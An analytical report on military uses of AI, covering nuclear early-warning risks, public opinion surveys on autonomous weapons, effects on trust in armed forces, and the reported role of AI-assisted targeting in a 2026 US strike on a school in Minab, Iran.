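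The closest practical test so far is Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, which suggests that damage to some nuclear forces doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use. But Russia has a very large arsenal, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up the attacks, so the case provides little evidence about a small nuclear power facing a large one. Russia did revise its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to explicitly include drones among the air and space attacks that could lead to nuclear use.

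SIPRI is also concerned about ordinary decision-support systems. A program that recommends nothing can still make a rival look more threatening through what it displays and how it words a summary. By the time leaders consider nuclear use, several such programs may have shaped their intelligence, and nobody may be able to explain how. A promise to keep a human in the nuclear decision wouldn't remove this problem.

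The danger depends partly on how quickly a state can launch and how many people must agree. Russia and the United States keep deployed missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads separately in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover an error. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike. SIPRI says China may require a collective decision, while AI Frontiers says the authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission. SIPRI suggests requiring several people to agree at critical points could catch technical failures and errors of judgment.

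### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz thinks the warnings and the replies could both be right at different times, because people's trust in a technology and its performance change at different speeds. In the first of his three stages, people expect more from a technology than it can do, and automation bias is most dangerous. After accidents or disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. In the last stage, knowledge and experience bring their trust into line with what the technology can do.

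His example of the second stage comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably hurt the army's performance. In early warning, too little trust could lead an officer to ignore a program that has correctly identified a false alarm.

Horowitz presents the stages as a simplified model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of excessive expectations. An accident can also make an organisation abandon a system it had begun to use. He thinks a little undue distrust of automated systems for detecting missile attacks might be useful, because it guards against automation bias.

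The third stage may be especially hard to reach in early warning. Drivers learn how far to trust a navigation app by seeing its mistakes. The better warning system in the table makes one visible mistake in 274 years, so officers would rarely get that experience. Exercises with simulated alarms could provide some of it, but only for faults that someone has thought to simulate.

The risk of accidents also depends on how quickly AI improves. Horowitz expects few accidents if AI improves so slowly that armed forces don't deploy it, or so quickly that it becomes reliable before they deploy it. He sees the greatest risk in between, when a system is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults.

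### Which states would take the risk?

Some governments would have more reason than others to deploy such a system. Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A confident state gains little from a faster but less reliable response, while a state that doubts it could retaliate may accept a higher risk of accidents to be sure that it can.

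| Country | Ability to retaliate | Relevant automation | Does the prediction fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Large, varied arsenal | Promises a human in the loop; planned a crewed B-21 | Yes |
| Russia | Large, varied arsenal, but weaker conventional forces than the United States | Perimeter and Poseidon, both disputed; talk of uncrewed bombers | Only with a further explanation |
| Pakistan | Smaller, less varied arsenal | No example from Horowitz | Untested |
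| North Korea | Smaller, less varied arsenal | No example from Horowitz | Untested |

The United States best fits the prediction that states are more likely to automate their nuclear forces when they doubt their ability to strike back after an attack. It is confident in that ability, although it has kept the option of launching on warning. Russia is harder to explain, because its arsenal should be among the hardest to destroy. Horowitz points to Russia's perceived conventional weakness, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it differs from doubt about a second strike. Russian leaders may also have that doubt, despite the size of their arsenal. To test this, a researcher would need evidence of the doubt other than Poseidon. Otherwise, any state that automates would count as insecure, and no case could contradict the prediction.

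Horowitz says only that North Korea "or even Pakistan" might be more tempted by automation. Both have reasons to worry about a first strike, and Pakistan is so close to India that missiles would arrive quickly. These concerns could motivate them to automate, but they aren't evidence that either country has done so.

If SIPRI is right about China's build-up, China responded to doubts about its deterrent by building more weapons. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military. The study found no project that used AI for nuclear decisions, though secret nuclear projects might not appear in such requests. Still, a state that can afford a larger arsenal has an alternative to risky automation, and Horowitz himself notes that larger arsenals could reduce the need for it. This would create a trade-off for arms control, since limits on warheads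 might make automation more attractive.

Horowitz also expects the type of government to matter. An autocrat who fears that soldiers would disobey an order to use nuclear weapons might accept more technical risk to have fewer people involved in a launch. AI Frontiers predicts the opposite, arguing that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to hand over important decisions.

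These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because a ruler could insist on deciding whether to launch while automating the jobs of the officers who would carry out the order. That would protect against software starting a war by itself, but it would also remove people who might question the order. Russia's record could reflect a wish to remove such people as easily as weakness in its conventional forces, and a single country's record can't show which matters more.

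### What governments have promised

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and intelligence as well as the launch. Congress later addressed the subject in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. AI Frontiers says the section "calls for" a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, which is weaker than a ban.

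President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered giving up that control. The agreement therefore rules out the least likely danger, but it would not stop a warning system from reporting a false attack to a leader with five minutes to decide.

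According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had declared by 2025 that they would keep human control over nuclear use. Horowitz cites Britain, China, France and the United States as examples.

Presidents Trump and Xi have since discussed AI more broadly, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

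Bessent described the agreement in two ways that don't quite match. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which could cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles. He then said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would allow automated weapons to fight freely once a person had approved the operation. His reported remarks don't mention nuclear weapons.

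China's published account is even vaguer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". It attributes these words to Xi alone and mentions neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. China had already used the phrase after the September talks, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the November understanding would work.

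Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen, repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control over launches. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and made no commitments on arms control.

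Horowitz suggests that nuclear powers could agree to keep a person in every launch decision, even if they use AI for early warning. He expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less willing to sign, because they may think an automatic response is worth the risk. Russia could discuss such an agreement in the new dialogue, but North Korea and Pakistan are not part of it.

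## What does the public think of autonomous weapons?

Presidents who promise to keep people in control of weapons have public support, at least when pollsters use similar words. In March 2026, Morning Consult polled 2,200 American adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). It found that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" rather than being left entirely to AI. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, only 57% said no, and 29% said yes. At least 4% of respondents must therefore have wanted human judgment and also accepted a machine that decides alone. Their answers may be consistent, since a commander who chooses to send out such a weapon has used some judgment.

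Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls as legal evidence. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience", and Human Rights Watch has argued that public revulsion at these weapons counts under it. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter describes a survey she ran in 2013 to check whether this revulsion was real. She found that most Americans opposed the weapons, including most military personnel. The argument that autonomy erodes trust in armed forces also starts from public disapproval, so it depends on how widespread and firm that disapproval is.

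### Six uses in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation funded the survey, and the polling company Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Answers ranged from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each group the software does more by itself from one use to the next. The last column of the table is the simple average of the nine national means.

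| Use of AI | Britain | United States | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
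| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

In every country, the fully autonomous weapon came last, and the three lethal uses together scored lower than the three non-lethal ones. Automation affected ratings much more when people might die. Chinese respondents rated drones that disrupt communications slightly higher than satellite analysis, although the drones are more automated. The largest drop in the table, about 0.4 points, is between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out.

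People rated software that picks targets for air strikes almost as highly as software that disrupts communications. But the question did not mention how long anyone would spend checking each target, so some respondents may have approved while assuming a more careful review than officers have time for.

Jungherr and colleagues' conclusion that the public is conditionally permissive holds for the autonomous weapon in Spain, Taiwan and China, where the means are close to 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Opinion looks divided in Britain, Germany and Finland. The British mean of 3.89 is below the midpoint of 4, though the gap could be due to chance, and Germany's 4.15 and Finland's 4.22 are only just above it. Jungherr and colleagues base their conclusion partly on every national mean being above 3.5, which they mistakenly call the midpoint, although they note elsewhere that the British mean is below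 4. The error makes no difference for the first five uses, where the lowest mean in any country is 4.45, but it makes acceptance of the autonomous weapon look stronger than it is.

The share of respondents who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who gave no rating tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy on principle than those who did, so the published means may overstate acceptance. In Germany, 246 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the autonomous weapon. If they had given it an average rating of 3.5, the national mean would have been just under 4.

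Respondents to the same survey judged autonomous weapons much more harshly when rating their agreement with several statements, again from 1 to 7. Spaniards averaged 6.09 for the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and 5.71 for the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Yet they gave the autonomous weapon in the list of uses an average of 4.87 for appropriateness. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because the list describes a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which sounds protective and doesn't mention killing anyone. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have counted for more if the survey had described an offensive weapon.

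### Who approves

General optimism about AI predicted approval best. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses combined. The scale's questions covered topics such as economic growth and crisis planning, and none mentioned weapons. Each extra point of hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force, went with 0.17 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had a coefficient of −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with everyday smart devices may matter more than fear of autonomous weapons.

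People one standard deviation above average in principled opposition to autonomous weapons rated the autonomous weapon 0.17 points lower, after adjustment for their other attitudes. People one standard deviation above average in optimism about AI rated it 0.74 points higher. So moral objections reduce support for the weapon itself but hardly affect support for satellite analysis or evacuation planning. A campaign against autonomous weapons may therefore not turn the public against military AI in general.

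Two results went against the researchers' expectations. People who saw more risks in AI supported its military use slightly more, with a coefficient of 0.10, and so did people with more confidence in the international order. To explain the first result, Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI in a rival's hands and so want their own country to have it, or that people who call AI risky mean that it is powerful. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on any scale, which would make unrelated answers rise together and could also hide part of the effect of moral objections. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, or show that optimism about AI causes approval of its military use.

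Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI lies between countries, so two Germans chosen at random will usually differ more than the average German and the average American do. In some countries, support was linked to security concerns. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were somewhat more supportive, and in Britain and the United States, support rose slightly with trust in the United States.

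### Opposition on principle and opposition that depends on results

Jungherr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of opposition to autonomous weapons, drawing on Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey's 2026 article *Morally Opposed?*. Some people think a machine should not decide to kill, however well it does so. Others expect bad results, such as dead civilians or lost battles, and would change their minds if they expected better ones. Both groups tell pollsters they are opposed, so researchers have to vary the results people expect and see whose opinions change.

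In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report an experiment with 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-backed operation against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can strike it with one of two drones. A pilot controls the first remotely and chooses its target, while a computer program chooses the target for the second. The researchers randomly varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, then asked participants which drone the commander should use.

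Each odds ratio in the table compares a row with the one above it. The odds are the number of people who preferred the autonomous drone divided by the number who preferred the other, so 7% means odds of 7 to 93. The last three percentages are calculated from the odds ratios and are approximate.

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
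| Nothing specific | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2, within chance | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for autonomous drones from a small minority to a majority. Most of the initial opposition therefore seems to depend on how well the drones perform, and many people apparently assume, unless told otherwise, that the machine will do worse. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But even people who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the human pilot.

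About a third of participants chose the remote-controlled drone even after reading that it was much more likely than the autonomous one to kill civilians by mistake. These participants are the most likely to oppose autonomous weapons on principle, though some may not have believed the figures. One participant in the group that read nothing about the risk wrote that killing people "needs to be done by human hands".

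The experiment also tested the effect of accountability, which critics consider central to public trust. Some participants who read that the risks were equal also read that military officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This did not significantly change their choice. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose it. The public seems to recognise the accountability problem without giving it much weight when choosing a weapon. However, one sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone. Participants also chose before the strike, and people may care much more about accountability after civilians have died.

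Concern for human dignity had a limited effect. A month later, 836 of the original participants answered questions about dignity, including one about a machine that would execute prisoners. Those more concerned about dignity had been more likely to choose the human pilot, but many set this concern aside when the autonomous drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human-piloted drone and by an autonomous one, although 41% thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. People may object on moral grounds without describing their objection as philosophers do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 60% of respondents said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one.

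Participants in the drone experiment had to choose between two ways of carrying out a strike, so those who preferred the autonomous drone did not necessarily approve of autonomous weapons. The enemy was also a terrorist group, against which Americans may accept methods they would reject against other enemies.

In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed the second problem with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, for which they preregistered their predictions and analysis. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents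 were more supportive overall. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the earlier American figures remain the best guide to how far opinion can move.

### How wording changes the answer

Two surveys of Americans in 2018 found quite different levels of support for autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 24% of Americans supported them and 52% opposed them. Its question described the weapons as selecting and attacking targets "without human intervention", unlike existing drones. In *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, which tracked opinion on several uses of AI, 40.7% were somewhat or very supportive. Differences in the samples and answer options may account for part of the gap.

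Rosendorf and his colleagues write that Ipsos ran its international polls on behalf of Human Rights Watch, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) names the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which the organisation co-founded, as the body that commissioned the December 2020 poll. In that poll, 62% of respondents across 28 countries were opposed to autonomous weapons, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure. About 66% of the opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable. Opposition seems far more principled in these answers than in the drone experiment. However, poll respondents could agree with a moral statement without accepting any trade-off, while participants in the experiment could keep a human in charge only by accepting more risk to civilians.

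Mentioning a rival can increase support for AI weapons. In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technological competition. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if another country was thought to be developing them, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%. Axios describes the poll as being about autonomous weapons, but its figures are for "AI-enabled weapons", which could include a missile whose target a person has chosen. The poll is therefore better evidence of how competition affects opinion than of how many people support weapons that choose their own targets.

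In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) studied this effect among 2,500 Americans. Jungherr and colleagues cite the study among research that links adversaries' behaviour to greater support for military AI. If the link is real, governments on both sides can win support for autonomous weapons by pointing to each other's behaviour, even if both publics would prefer that nobody had them.

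Researchers have argued over whether surveys about autonomous weapons should mention considerations such as military effectiveness and the protection of soldiers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a 2015 experiment in which 61% of Americans supported autonomous weapons described as protecting American soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the weapons were described as offensive and no more effective. Horowitz published similar experimental results in 2016 and argued that opposition depends on context. Carpenter objected to his method on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, and preferred open-ended questions that don't supply respondents with arguments.

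Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that almost any question, including hers, steers people in some way. He argued that his scenarios resemble the arguments politicians would make in a real debate. He added that a question about autonomous weapons mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, so a pacifist who dislikes all weapons counts as an opponent of autonomy.

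A plain question is better for learning what people think now, which is what matters for an appeal to the public conscience, while an experiment is better for predicting how they would respond to a campaign or a war. The drone experiment also addresses the problem of Horowitz's pacifist, because both options were armed drones and only autonomy differed. Even then, just 7% chose the autonomous drone when they read nothing specific about the risks.

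### How firm is opinion?

People consistently rank fully autonomous weapons below other military uses of AI, in countries as different as China and Finland. They are much less settled on whether these weapons are acceptable. Their answers depend on the expected number of civilian deaths and how rivals behave, and a sizeable minority has no answer. American support for autonomous weapons fell from 40.7% in 2018 to 31% by 2020, even though the scenario did not change. Opposition in Ipsos' international polls stayed almost level, at 61% and 62%, though the set of countries changed.

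Public opinion would probably shift less easily than opinion did in the drone experiment. Participants read that data from earlier operations showed which drone was safer, and nobody disputed it. An armed force that announced such a figure would face critics who questioned how it had counted civilians. A single well-documented massacre might outweigh years of good statistics, because people tend to forgive human errors more readily than a machine's. Opinion that depends on results can turn against autonomous weapons as quickly as in their favour. The roughly one-third of participants who kept choosing the human pilot are a more stable opposition. A group that size could matter in an election, but it is well short of the 61% or 62% in the Ipsos headlines.

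Approval of these weapons is also a poor measure of trust in the armed forces that would use them. Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao (2023) measured support for uses of AI separately from trust in them in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, a study of 1,008 Americans. The Gallup poll shows how support and trust could differ for weapons. An American who comes to support autonomous weapons because China is building them has no new reason to think that the weapons are reliable or that the Pentagon is honest. She may even trust both less than before and still support the weapons because she thinks the country has no choice.

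A German who considers autonomous weapons immoral may still have great confidence in the German army because he expects it never to use them. To find out whether he would lose that confidence if the army used them, researchers have to describe what the armed forces did and then ask about the armed forces themselves. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer have begun to do this in experiments on trust and blame.

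## Does autonomy change trust in the armed forces?

Autonomy lowers trust in an armed force only if people hold the institution responsible for what its machines do or for how it behaves afterwards. Trust is most likely to change after a deadly mistake, or when people first learn what autonomous systems the military has been using.

### Reasons for trust to fall or rise

Suppose targeting software selects the wrong house and the strike kills a family. The operator says he was only supervising, his commander says the system had passed its tests, and the manufacturer says the unit set it up badly. All three may be telling the truth, but if people see nobody held responsible for the deaths, they may conclude that the army protects its own, whatever they think of the software.

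Secrecy about targeting software can damage public trust even when the software makes no mistakes. Armed forces withhold details partly because an enemy could exploit them. But if a leak reveals that software chose targets the government said officers had chosen, people may doubt the government's other statements too.

People may also come to feel that the military kills carelessly, and those who do may object even to a strike that hit the right person. In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points". *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) connects this warning to a wider body of research.

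Autonomy could also raise trust by reducing deaths among a country's own soldiers or among bystanders. For each explanation, the table shows what should affect trust if it is right and what should make little difference.

| Explanation | Trust should depend on | Trust should depend little on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for errors | Whether a named person takes responsibility | Whether a person or software chose the target |
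| Secrecy | Whether the military disclosed the system before a leak did | How many people died |
| Careless killing | How much thought a person gave to the attack | Whether the target was correct |
| Fewer of the country's own casualties | How many of its soldiers die | Who or what chose the target |
| Fewer mistakes | The record of civilian deaths | Whether a person approved each attack |

If trust rose as much with remotely piloted Reapers as with autonomous weapons, the rise would not be due to autonomy. Similarly, if trust fell as far after an unpunished mistake by a pilot as after one by a machine, the cause would be the lack of punishment. Autonomy would then reduce trust only if it made unpunished mistakes more common.

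### Who gets the blame

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied how much a military system did by itself, between full human control and full machine autonomy, and studied support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed a drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. They divided trust in the system into confidence that it works reliably and interpersonal trust, the sort people usually place in someone they believe means well.

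Zwald and colleagues found that the level of autonomy had little effect on trust in reliability. Interpersonal trust and blame on the operator both fell as the machine did more. The researchers emphasise their findings on trust and blame, not on support for force.

The result on blame supports the first half of the critics' argument. People reasonably hold the operator less responsible when the machine has done more of the work. But the blame may have moved to the commander who chose the weapon, the company that built it or the politicians who bought it. If it moved to a commander, the public would still have somebody to hold to account, and arguably the right person. The critics' full argument holds only if the blame disappears or falls on the armed forces as a whole.

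The result on reliability is surprising because Americans in the drone survey by Rosendorf and his colleagues expected the autonomous drone to hit the wrong target more often than the remote-controlled one. The questions may explain the difference, since a person can think that two systems both generally work and still expect one to make more mistakes when telling a farmer from an insurgent.

How people judge a mistake also depends on whether they think someone could have foreseen it. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes Roblin's dissertation, which used six survey experiments that presented civilian deaths as accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support for the use of force was lower when the deaths were presented as foreseeable than when they were presented as accidental. A software error might therefore do little harm to a military's standing if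 it looks like bad luck, but much more if officers had ignored a warning about it. However, Roblin's result is about support for force, not confidence in the armed forces.

### Trusting the machine or the organisation

*Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024) found that people drew their own distinction between trust in the AI system and trust in the organisation. In May 2022, 20 members of the public talked online in four groups for about an hour. The British researchers asked them what they thought AI in defence might be, when it was acceptable and whether they trusted it. The distinction was one of the four main themes the researchers identified in the transcripts.

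Participants found it hard to trust a machine and wanted a person involved in any critical decision. Their views of the military varied more. One trusted it "to some degree", depending on what "trust" meant. Another reasoned that any technology is only as good as the people who create it. For someone who thinks like that, trust in a machine depends on trust in the organisation behind it. A survey might then find that people who distrust autonomous weapons also distrust the army, even if the weapons had not lowered their trust in it.

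The groups repeatedly raised accountability. Nearly four years before American forces bombed a school in Iran, one participant imagined that AI had decided to bomb a compound that turned out to be a school, and asked whether the programmer, the person overseeing the drone or the people in the room would be responsible.

Participants wanted more information but accepted that the military couldn't tell them everything without also informing an enemy. One thought the public would learn what the military was doing only through leaks. Another argued that voters don't need to know military secrets but do need enough information to debate the ethics. This suggests that people may accept secrecy about how a weapon works more readily than secrecy about whom it killed, although the researchers did not test this.

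A sample of twenty volunteers can show which considerations come to mind, but not how common they are. The team recruited them through a university's databases and social media, and no group covered ages 41 to 50. One of the researchers works for the defence ministry's laboratory. In *Public perceptions of AI use in military contexts*, Hadlington, Binder and Karanika-Murray describe the wider project as commissioned work worth £91,000 that produced two internal reports for that laboratory. A ministry that wants the public to accept military AI has an interest in the findings, though none of this makes them wrong. Hadlington and colleagues themselves worry that misconceptions could lead to too much regulation.

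### What the long-running polls can show

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in the military. The figures below, from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), combine the answers "a great deal" and "quite a lot".

| Poll | Confidence in the military | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | 66% | Three months before the September 11 attacks |
| June 2003 | 82% | Two months after the fall of Baghdad |
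| May 2004 | 75% | Weeks after the Abu Ghraib photographs |
| June 2007 | 69% | Heavy fighting in Iraq |
| June 2009 | 82% | First months of Obama's presidency |
| June 2018 | 74% | Second year of Trump's first term |
| June 2021 | 69% | Two months before the fall of Kabul |
| June 2022 | 64% | The year after the withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| June 2023 | 60% | Lowest reading in over two decades |
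| June 2025 | 62% | First months of Trump's second term |
| June 2026 | 61% | Over three months into the war with Iran |

Confidence in the armed forces dropped by 14 points between 2018 and 2023 and has barely moved since. The drop came before the United States used AI-assisted targeting on the scale seen in the war with Iran. Autonomy could still have lowered confidence if other events raised it at the same time.

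Party politics is the most obvious of these other influences. In June 2026, 88% of Republicans had confidence in the military, against 61% of independents and 42% of Democrats. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* argues that confidence in institutions now varies with who holds power. After the presidency changed hands in 2025, Gallup found that Republicans' average confidence in nine institutions had risen by nine points and Democrats' had fallen by five. If a weapon lowered confidence in the military by a few points among either group, the effect would be very hard to detect amid swings of that size.

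Some Democrats may object more to how the government uses the military than to the people in it. *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese) reports that 70% of Democrats would trust a person with military experience to do well in elected office. By comparison, 42% of Democrats have confidence in the military as an institution. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is large.

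Lost wars also influence confidence in the military. Confidence fell by five points in the year of the Afghanistan withdrawal, but it had been declining since 2018, and *Confidence in U.S. Military Lowest in Over Two Decades* reported drops across party groups. American forces also used armed drones throughout the war in Afghanistan. Gallup's question doesn't cover people's reasons, so a loss of confidence during those years could have been a reaction to the defeat, the drones, both or neither.

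Deployments at home add to the difficulty. President Trump sent National Guard troops and marines to Los Angeles in June 2025, and National Guard troops to Washington that August. These deployments might lower confidence in the military among people who opposed them and raise it among supporters, leaving the national figure unchanged.

Public reaction to American soldiers' abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq shows how differently people can judge a war and the military. According to Inkstick, support for the war fell sharply after CBS broadcast photographs of the abuse in 2004. Confidence in the military that May was seven points below its unusually high level of June 2003, but still above its level before September 11. A year later it was 74%.

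Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), which draws on surveys in more than 140 countries, reports that confidence in the armed forces is 72% in the median country, higher than 20 years ago. Drones spread widely over those two decades, so they have at least not caused a general collapse of trust. But many of the countries surveyed have few autonomous weapons, and people in some of them may hesitate to criticise the army to an interviewer.

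### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had found the United States responsible. The target was an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. According to people briefed on the investigation, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had worked out the coordinates for the Tomahawk missile strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

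Reported death tolls from the Minab strike differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, including 168 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

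The mistake seems to have begun years earlier. According to press reports summarised in a letter from 25 Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), an analyst noted in 2019 that the site appeared to have become a school, but entered the note in a digital tool that had no link to the authoritative targeting database. Reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years, but the database still did not change. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, adds that databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

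Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. The headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives its sources' view. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system. Its headline makes a much stronger claim than these findings support. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, traces the findings to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review.

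Both accounts could be true. People made the original mistake in the database, which listed a school as a naval base, but software that draws on it will pass the error on, and EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Palantir's Maven system recommended the site. Semafor describes Maven as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes. With more time, somebody might have compared old satellite pictures with newer ones, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. But several slower reviews since 2019 had failed to correct the database, so more time might not have saved the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points out that AI is supposed to close gaps like the one between the analyst's note and the database.

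### What the Pentagon and Palantir have said

The Pentagon has said very little. The head of Central Command told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An initial version had reportedly already reached his command in April. In July a defence official told CNN that it was ongoing. The findings had still not been released on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

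Trump first suggested that Iran could be to blame. By July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that there could be "a conclusive report" and suggested, without evidence, that imagery of American missile fragments might be AI-generated. After four months, his administration had not directly accepted the blame (AP, 2026).

Cohen also reports that the military had not ordered a standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Another CNN source said both reviews could have run at the same time.

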